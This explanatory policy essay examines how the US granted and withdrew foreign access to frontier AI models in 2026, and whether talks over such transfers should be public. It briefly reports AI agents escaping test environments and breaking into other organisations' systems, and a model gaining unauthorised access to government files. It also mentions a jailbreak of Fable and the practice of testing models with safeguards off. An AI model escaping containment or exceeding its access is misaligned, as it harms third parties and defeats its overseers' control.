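# Confidential versus public negotiation over transfers of dangerous AI capabilities between states

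## What states transfer, and which parts of a transfer can be secret

Governments have long decided which other countries may obtain the dangerous technologies that their own laboratories and firms produce. Since 2022 the United States has done this with AI, first with the chips used to train models and then with the models themselves. It makes some of these decisions through published rules and others through private letters or conversations, and people disagree about how much of the process the public should see.

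In September 2026 the White House privately asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests such models, until US authorities had tested them. The request became public when Politico reported it, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says a senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models.

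### Forms of transfer, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

A transfer is any act that lets another state use a capability it lacked. A state can hand over a finished model, allow the sale of hardware for making one, or let foreigners use a model that it keeps within its borders.

Served access is the easiest kind of transfer to undo. The model stays on its developer's computers, and the foreign user sends it tasks over the internet and receives only its output, so the developer can cut off access at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. Users cannot copy the model, but they can copy its output,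 and a list of flaws in a power company's software stays useful after the account closes. The developer also does not always know who the user is. In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used ordinary commercial accounts to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations.

Pre-release testing access lets a government body examine a model before the public has it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with developers that allow tests before release, further assessments afterwards and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The tester learns early what attackers may soon be able to do and has time to warn the country's defenders. It may also get a more dangerous version than any customer will, because testers often ask developers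 to turn off the safeguards so they can measure the full capability. A developer can end this access as quickly as it ends a subscription, but the testers will still know what they found and can pass it on.

A seller cannot take chips back once it has shipped them. The buyer can use them to train its own models and to run anyone else's. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the working unit of frontier computing in 2026 is a cluster of about 100,000 chips, which costs three to five billion dollars. Nobody can duplicate a chip cheaply, but a buyer can resell it or rent it out to developers from a third country. The seller keeps some leverage because the hardware ages fast and the buyer will want the next generation.

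Know-how, the knowledge of how to build and train models, spreads through papers, software and people, and no government can recall it. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway, through academic publication and open-source code, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. AI know-how probably spreads more slowly than knowledge of encryption did, because much of it is practical experience inside a few laboratories, which Woodward and Rogoyski count among the things money alone does not buy.

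Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without its developer. The giver cannot take them back, and the recipient can easily copy them and train the safeguards out of them. When a developer publishes its weights, every state gets them at once, including states that the developer's own government might have refused. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI and CAISI found that it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models (those whose developers keep the weights) did so six or seven times.

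How hard a transfer is to undo is a poor guide to how much harm it could cause, though. Better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the weights of a two-year-old model may be less useful to an attacker than a week of remote access to the newest one.

### Why the same capability serves attackers and defenders

A capability is dangerous when hostile or careless people could use it to cause severe harm. The ability to break into computer systems has driven most of the decisions of 2026. A model with this ability reads software until it finds a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, writes a program to exploit it, and repeats the process from machine to machine until it controls the target system.

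The newest evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while an older one failed every time. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These results weaken Woodward and Rogoyski's claim, made a few months earlier, that AI exploits existing gaps and does not yet create access where basic security is sound. They do not show that a model can break into any well-defended organisation, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were responding, and a mistake in a router's configuration gave the models a better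 starting position than the designers intended.

The price matters as much as the skill, because sophisticated intrusions used to need a team of experienced people, and the shortage of them limited how many attacks anyone could mount. At $168 a run, that limit mostly goes away.

Defenders also want models that find software flaws. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that a model which finds flaws efficiently is useful both to the people who write software and to the people who attack it. Defenders and attackers do the same work until the model finds a flaw, after which defenders write a repair and attackers write an exploit. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in the widely used database engine SQLite, and Google got it repaired before they could use it. *Harnessing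 frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how models can also strengthen systems in advance, help to detect and investigate intrusions, and automate part of the response.

A government therefore cannot easily transfer only the defensive capabilities. Developers try to approximate such a transfer by adding safeguards and vetting customers, but both measures depend on the model staying on the developer's computers.

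A government can choose the order in which people get the tool. According to a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, the first model to attract wide alarm, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, belongs to a class of capability likely to spread. The commentary cites similar work at OpenAI and at the Chinese firm 360 Digital Security Group. AISI expects that open-weight models may have abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If that is right, withholding a model from another state delays its access to such abilities by perhaps a year, and the value of the delay depends on who repairs their systems in that time. The American official's explanation in September, that repairs at home come before sharing, fits this reading.

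### Why a state would share at all

Only the United States and China have firms that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Woodward and Rogoyski call these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. A producer that transferred nothing would avoid some risks but give up several things it wants.

One reason for a state to share AI capabilities is the safety of its allies. Allied governments and companies run much of the same software and connect their networks, so an attacker who gets into one may reach the rest. An ally without frontier models still faces attackers who have nearly comparable ones through open weights or abused accounts. Another reason is money. Foreign users bring in a growing share of American developers' revenue, and the United Arab Emirates alone has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI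 at home and abroad since early 2024. Sharing also gives a state influence. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

The remaining reason is to discourage other states from racing to build their own. The usual precedent is GPS, the satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and Europe responded by building GLONASS, BeiDou and Galileo, even though Europe had been a US ally for decades. The three systems cost tens of billions of dollars in total, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

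These last two reasons conflict. Access gives the giver influence because the giver can withdraw it, but it discourages duplication only if the recipient believes that the giver won't. The GPS comparison probably overstates the race that would follow, however. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the two producers credibly on a path to independent frontier capability, so a dependent state that loses confidence in Washington is more likely to stockpile open weights, many of them Chinese, than to train a rival model.

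### Four kinds of decision

Headlines about a government "blocking" or "restoring" access can describe quite different acts, and the difference affects who is entitled to an explanation.

A unilateral control is an order or rule that a state imposes on firms under its jurisdiction. Export controls are the main example. The government lists goods, software and technical knowledge, and a firm that wants to send a listed item abroad applies for a licence. Officials then consider the item, destination, recipient and intended use. US controls continue to apply after an item is exported, so a foreign buyer may need American permission to pass it to a third country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The receiving state has no formal role in these controls.

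Such a control can be public. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that for the first time put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations and sorted countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies in the top tier. Each country's tier was public, and allies in the middle tier complained. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on the same statute but came as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule. The order was also legally new, since officials had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software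 as an export.

A deal between a government and a company can have the same effect without an order, so a foreign government that loses access this way has no order to contest. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes an agreement under which OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a handful of American organisations that the White House had approved. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that developers' lists of partners for their cyber models will now need government approval as well, although a White House official called the companies' participation "voluntary".

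In a bargain between two states, such as the American arrangement with the Emirates, each side gives something and can complain if the other breaks its word. A multilateral rule commits a group of states to common restrictions. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) set such restrictions on Western technology during the Cold War, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, now covers goods with both civilian and military uses.

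The September request involved all four. It was an informal understanding with two companies, and it carried weight because the same administration had used a unilateral control against one of them in June. It affected an ally, and the British government responded by stressing how closely it worked with Washington. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In the week the story broke, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York arguing for a single set of global principles on AI, which President Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme". A British member of parliament would have had trouble working out whom to ask about who had made the decision and under what authority.

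### Five things a state can keep secret

A state can also hide one part of a transfer and publish another. It helps to separate five parts:

- Existence: whether there is a transfer, or a refusal, at all. Outsiders did not know of the September request until Politico reported it. An older and darker example is the protocol dividing eastern Europe that Germany and the Soviet Union attached to their public non-aggression pact of 1939. Moscow did not admit to it until 1989.
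- Talks: the offers and objections along the way. In the summer of 2026 the White House met with developers about a framework for testing their models. No participant has publicly described a final agreement, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), though it leaked that three companies had sent in joint comments on a draft.
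- Terms: what each side must do. The government has not published that framework, and only the participating companies know the details, as the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports.
- Grounds: the criteria for a decision and the reasons for applying them to this case. A June 2026 executive order gives the US government an early look at "covered models", and a classified threshold settles which models those are, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.
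- Performance: what the parties delivered, and whether they kept their promises. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, made some of this public in September 2026, in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model and said that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as Mint reports.

Real cases mix public and secret parts in odd ways. The public learned of the June order to Anthropic almost at once, because customers around the world lost a service they were using, but the Commerce Department published no criteria for it. By contrast, the terms and numerical threshold of the 2025 framework were published, so anyone could dispute them.

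The most famous demand for openness in diplomacy ran together two of these parts, the talks and the terms. In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson, whose European partners in the First World War had bound themselves by secret treaties, put "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" first among his Fourteen Points. Read literally, the phrase requires public talks as well as public terms. But by June Wilson was telling the Senate that negotiators should work without undue publicity and that governments should publish the completed treaty, according to a cable printed in the Dominion's *Secret Diplomacy* (1918). In October *Interpretation of the 14 Points Plan*, written by the journalists Cobb and Lippmann (1918) for Wilson's adviser Edward House, said that diplomats could talk in confidence but that nothing they said would bind anyone unless it appeared in the published text. Their reason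 was that every state was to help enforce the new treaties, and a state cannot take on obligations it does not know about. The League of Nations later turned the demand for open covenants into a duty to register treaties.

Separating talks from terms makes some old disputes easier to resolve. The British politician and former diplomat Harold Nicolson wrote in *Foreign Policy*, a newspaper item, that open methods arouse public passions and wreck agreements, while secret methods may commit a country to undertakings that its people do not support. The first danger comes from publishing the talks and the second from hiding the terms, so a government can at least try to avoid both by keeping the talks private and publishing the terms. In *Secret Diplomacy*, the American political scientist and diplomat Reinsch (1922) thought that secrecy about methods did less harm than secrecy about aims and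 agreements. He still called it a tragic mistake that the peacemakers of 1919 had met behind closed doors. Most of what they said got out anyway, so mixed with rumour that the public gave up trying to follow it.

Wilson's compromise also assumes that the talks end in a publishable text, but many AI transfers produce none. The September request, for example, was a message to two companies. Served access is a continuing relationship that a developer or its government can change overnight, so published terms may be out of date within months. Even with a complete and current text, a refused state would not know why its neighbour had been accepted, and the neighbour would not know whether it had received what it was promised.

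## How access to American models was granted and withdrawn in 2026

Most of what outsiders know about transfers of AI models between states comes from the treatment of two Anthropic models. Claude Mythos is the company's strongest tool for finding and exploiting software flaws, and only vetted organisations can use it. Claude Fable has stronger safeguards, and Anthropic sells it to the general public. Between June and October 2026, the US government changed its position on foreign access to Anthropic's models five times.

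### Access before the June order

In April Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos only to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that would use it to repair flaws in their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI also had access. By June organisations in more than fifteen countries were using the model, including some in health care, communications, power and water, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. Anthropic did not offer the European Union access until early June, after weeks of negotiations.

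On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on "covered models" that gave the US government a larger role in choosing users. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick the "trusted partners" that get it early. The director of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, decides whether a model crosses the classified threshold (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

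About a week later, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI kept testing models for the government's own use. It published an assessment again on 23 July, jointly with AISI, but of a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

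### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to apply for a licence before supplying Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company announced the same day that it was switching off both models for everyone.

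Lutnick cited two legal provisions but did not say what had gone wrong. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, known flaws that rival models could find without a jailbreak. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks.

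Anthropic had a commercial interest in opposing the restriction, and it could rebut only the evidence it had seen. But more than eighty cybersecurity leaders at firms such as Nvidia and Adobe also asked the government to drop the restriction. They said Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance over rival models, including a freely available Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (2026).

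Outsiders have less information about the government's side. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to an Amazon researcher's finding, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on to officials. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's part. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI does such work. People outside the government therefore cannot compare its assessment with Anthropic's.

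Politics may have played a part. Earlier in the year the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, responded to the June order by posting that every passing day proved him right. But two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the government's request, so a grudge against Anthropic cannot fully explain the restrictions.

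Kessler also told the committee that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval. The order cut off every US ally, and Lutnick did not have to consult the State Department first.

The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and a US official then confirmed that the letter existed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, several members of Congress sent the Commerce Department questions about it. Their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), shows that they had inferred even the order's legal form from public accounts and conversations with experts.

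### Is served access an export?

Lutnick's order depended on the unsettled legal claim that a company exports something when a foreigner types a question into a model running on American computers. Export law covers shipments abroad and "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. A person who queries the model receives only its answer, not controlled technology or source code.

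The Commerce Department had long taken the opposite view of similar services. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that the department does not already have that power.

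The best argument for the department concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If access lets a user rebuild much of the model, then giving access resembles giving away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument hard to fit to the existing rules. In 2016 the department said that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The rules on deemed exports also exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code from it.

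The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology, if it contains information that someone needs to develop a controlled item. This avoids the dispute over what counts as a release, because the user certainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help to make.

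The order's scope is another difficulty. One of the provisions Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it worldwide, including to Canadian office workers and the British government. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits the models better, but it covers only exports and transfers, and it doesn't settle whether giving someone access to a model counts as either.

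Served access is a transfer, but under the rules as they stood in June it was probably not an export. This gap is a problem for a government that wants to control dangerous capabilities, because a state with a subscription can do much of what a state with the weights can do, for as long as the subscription lasts. Congress could close the gap by passing the bill. The department could also add models above a stated level of capability to its public control list, as Mayer Brown suggests, to show all developers where the threshold is.

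A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so the government did not have to defend its claim for long. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, "including deemed export". He withdrew the control without giving up the theory behind it, so the government could rely on that theory again in a later letter.

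### What allied governments asked for

The order came three days before the G7 summit in Évian, France. Accounts differ on whether Britain asked for an exemption. The Telegraph reported that the government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend lobbying the White House for one, and that a source close to Trump said there was no chance of it. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a similar report from the New York Post, which also quoted an official. But Starmer's spokesperson told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*.

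Each account suits the people who gave it. A prime minister gains nothing by admitting that he asked and was turned down, and White House officials may like to look firm. The accounts could both be true if British officials pressed for access without formally requesting an exemption. Later events make the American sources somewhat more credible. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported at the time that officials had indicated they were more likely to relax the order for the whole world than for one country, and two weeks later they relaxed it worldwide.

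Three diplomatic sources told reporters that several delegations talked to Lutnick at the summit's opening dinner on 15 June about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies. In early July, Chatham House still described the scheme as talk, and warned that it would deepen other countries' fears of a security gap between those with access and those without.

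Some governments responded in public. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be mistaken not to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The European Commission, which had lost its offer of Mythos within days, said that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners.

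After the order ended, the EU and the United Arab Emirates asked for different things. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about Mythos and said the EU had a cyber model from OpenAI in the meantime. He added that European legislation was not up for negotiation. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked for a say in the process so that partners could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*). The EU could in principle get what it wanted from a company, but only the US government could meet the Emirati request, which would require it to share its criteria.

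### The exemption and the lifting of the order

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying he had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos. He dropped the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. Albergotti and Smith (2026) broke the news that evening in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reporting that the exemption covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. It also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so a British engineer at a listed American firm could use Mythos even though the British government could not. Fable, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed under the full restriction.

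Four days later Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarises, Anthropic had first agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. A promise to cooperate is hard for outsiders to check. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He did not make clear whether the model, its safeguards, or only the company's relationship with the government had changed in that time.

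Fable came back worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos did not. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to more organisations, including international partners. It no longer needed a licence to do this, but it still consulted officials on which foreigners could have the model. Kessler's testimony in July helps to explain why. He said developers now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order, which is officially voluntary.

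### The testing framework and the trusted partners

The executive order called for a framework under which companies would submit models for testing, and the White House said it had finished one by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was working with companies on safety measures it kept secret, and that lawmakers had attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

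According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that it took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model and had found the process "productive", but a developer that failed a review would have less reason to mention it.

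The White House defended the secrecy partly by saying that tests related to national security could involve classified information. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, its spokesperson said that even where material was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework and related records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which customers could have a technology that affects governments and economies abroad, without oversight from Congress or the public. In September the group narrowed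 its request and reached an agreement with the government about producing documents. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of them, The Information reported a few days later in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Along with the refusal, government lawyers supplied an index that describes each withheld record without disclosing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages. One record is the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the June executive order, which the government cited as the record on the framework's legal authority. The government withheld the draft as privileged because it includes a discussion of that authority with government lawyers.

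The other 28 records show how the trusted-partner system worked. In these emails and one Commerce Department letter, dated 25 June to 17 September, officials tell AI developers which partners may use a covered model before its release. The "list" is therefore a series of approvals, which officials were still issuing eleven weeks after Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Anthropic. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that in September companies were eager to join, but people outside the administration found the programme opaque.

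The government's case for withholding the names is fairly good. It says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that developers gave it for national security purposes. An attacker could also use the names to find organisations whose access was worth stealing, or to work out which had not yet had a chance to repair their systems. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that a classified threshold keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

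These reasons are weaker for the rest of the material. An attacker would learn little from the number of approved partners in each country, or from how a foreign hospital or ministry might apply. The government says it cannot separate any releasable part from the 60 pages, so an allied government cannot learn from the index whether any approved partners were outside the United States.

### How AISI lost early access and regained it

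On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the next version of its restricted model, only to vetted American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had released a model that AISI had not been able to test beforehand. The Financial Times broke the news about a week later. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked for the exclusion but could not confirm it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the newspaper's report. Anthropic declined to comment.

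Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, then wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that he confirmed AISI did not have the model and said Anthropic had made clear at the release that nobody outside the United States had it. The committee could conclude from this that the company had not singled Britain out, but de Zoete did not explain who had made the decision or why.

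On 24 September, Politico reported a likely reason for AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1. A senior US official and another person familiar with the matter told it that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* recounts that the companies had to choose between a long-standing partner and the risk of angering the White House. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the exclusion to the request, but the date of the request, which would settle the matter, is not public.

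The official told Politico that the policy applied to "every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, only days before Anthropic denied AISI access. This would fit the policy if American testers had already finished with Astra, which is possible, since Altman said OpenAI had submitted it for review. Otherwise, the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

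The administration had a plausible security reason for wanting to go first. Anthropic had admitted that its agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In the week of Politico's report, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard. An unreleased model is riskiest while testers run it with its safeguards off, so a government might reasonably limit how many places do this at once. But AISI was an odd body to leave out, because it had published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. The official gave a different reason, that American systems needed protection first, which justifies only a delay. AISI still did not have Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks after American organisations began using it.

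On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. Developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The public learned of both the request and its withdrawal from newspapers. Reports of the reversal concern access to new models before release, so they don't establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. A change made this quietly would be easy to undo, because neither government announced any terms that the other could invoke.

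### Which parts of each decision were secret

The table sorts the main decisions by the five parts of a transfer that a government can hide. "Partly" means some details became public, usually through a leak.

| Decision | Existence | Talks | Terms | Grounds | Performance | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement, 12 June | Public the same day | Secret | Public after four days | Legal provisions only | Visible to every user | Anthropic's announcement; Bloomberg's publication of the letter |
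| Exemption for listed organisations, 26 June | Public the same day | Secret | Partly; government withholds partners' names | "Appropriate safeguards", without details | Partly | News report based on the letter |
| Lifting of the requirement, 30 June | Public the same day | Secret | Partly | Partly | Fable's return visible; Anthropic's promises hard to check | Posts by Anthropic and Lutnick; letter seen by Reuters |
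| Approvals of trusted partners, June to September | Public in outline | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret | Companies' statements; index of withheld records |
| Testing framework, 31 July | Public | Partly | Secret | Secret; threshold classified | Secret unless a company speaks | White House statement; lawsuit |
| Request to withhold models from AISI | Secret until 24 September | Secret | Partly | An unnamed official's explanation | Partly | Politico; de Zoete's letter for the lack of access |
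| Withdrawal of that request, October | Reported, not announced | Secret, apart from reports of lobbying | Secret | Secret | Unclear | The Telegraph |

Whether the public learned of a decision depended mostly on who lost access. The June order cut off customers around the world, so the government could not have hidden it. AISI's exclusion affected one public body and took about a week to come out, and the request behind it took longer. Governments can therefore keep quiet about refusing early testing access, but not about restricting a commercial service.

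The government did not fully explain any of these decisions, which makes it hard to judge whether the June order did any good. The government's case is that it kept a dangerous capability away from hostile users for eighteen days while it dealt with a weakness in the safeguards. It had reason to act fast if the weakness was serious, and to keep the jailbreak technique secret until Anthropic had fixed the problem. But defenders in allied countries lost the same tool for just as long, and Anthropic maintained that attackers could get equivalent help from other models. To weigh these effects, an outsider would need to know how serious the jailbreak was and what defenders left unrepaired in the meantime.

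## Whether closed doors help states agree

The quarrel over AISI's early access ended after a British minister lobbied the White House in private, and the administration never had to announce that it had backed down. Diplomats often defend closed-door talks by arguing that officials concede more easily when nobody at home is watching. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this idea, which help show when closed doors would produce better agreements.

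### The argument from posturing

In closed-door bargaining, the public may see the result but not the offers made along the way. The argument for it is that when people at home are watching, negotiators take a harder line than their interests require, and this posturing makes talks more likely to fail. Closing the door would remove the audience, and with it the reason to posture.

In the models, an audience of voters or ministers rewards a hard line that hurts its own interests because it can't tell directly whether its negotiator is loyal or competent. It judges instead by the behaviour it can see.

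Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, modelled negotiations in which constituents do not know whether their negotiator shares their aims or is too close to the other side, and the negotiator wants to keep their trust. When talks are public, a sensible compromise looks suspicious because a disloyal negotiator might have offered it too. A loyal negotiator therefore holds out for longer than the situation justifies. But openness also helps constituents hold officials to account, so Stasavage treats the choice as a trade-off.

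His four hypotheses concern when open or closed bargaining does more good and who will prefer each. The reasoning behind them suggests that constituents who mostly trust their negotiators gain little by watching the talks and lose some deals by doing so, while constituents with good reason for distrust may accept more failed talks to catch a betrayal. Negotiators will often want privacy in both situations, honest ones so they can compromise and dishonest ones so they can avoid being caught. The public can therefore learn little about a negotiator's honesty from a request for privacy.

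In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, Fingleton and Raith assume that people at home are unsure how skilled their negotiator is at assessing what the other side wants. A skilled negotiator demands a lot from an opponent who badly needs a deal and less from one who is ready to walk away, but an unskilled negotiator can't tell the two apart. When people at home can follow every move, cautious offers may reveal a lack of skill, so unskilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private. This makes delay and failure more likely, and Fingleton and Raith conclude that negotiating behind closed doors is more efficient.

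This version fits talks about AI rather well. Legislators can easily see whether an official sounded firm, but few could tell whether the official correctly judged how much a foreign government would give up for access to a model, or how far that government's laboratories lag behind.

However, in Fingleton and Raith's closed-door case, the people at home still observe the final outcome. Their result therefore supports hiding the talks, but a government that also wants to hide the agreed terms needs another argument.

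Leaders can also create problems before talks begin by publicly promising what they will bring home. Leventoglu and Tarar (2005) studied such promises in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*. Suppose two leaders have 10 to divide and one has publicly promised to get at least 7. If that leader would lose more than 5 in support at home by settling for 5, the leader would rather have no deal. The promise then works as leverage, because the other side does better to take 3 than nothing. But the other leader can make the same promise, and together they would need 14. When both would lose similar amounts of support for breaking their word, Leventoglu and Tarar find that each gains by making a high public demand whatever the other does, and that both end up worse off than if neither had made one.

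Keeping the offers private doesn't free leaders from promises they made in public before the talks. To avoid being bound this way, they would have to hide the existence of the talks, or at least avoid making public demands until they had settled the terms. That is much more secrecy than leaders need in the posturing models, and the public would have no chance to object until late in the process.

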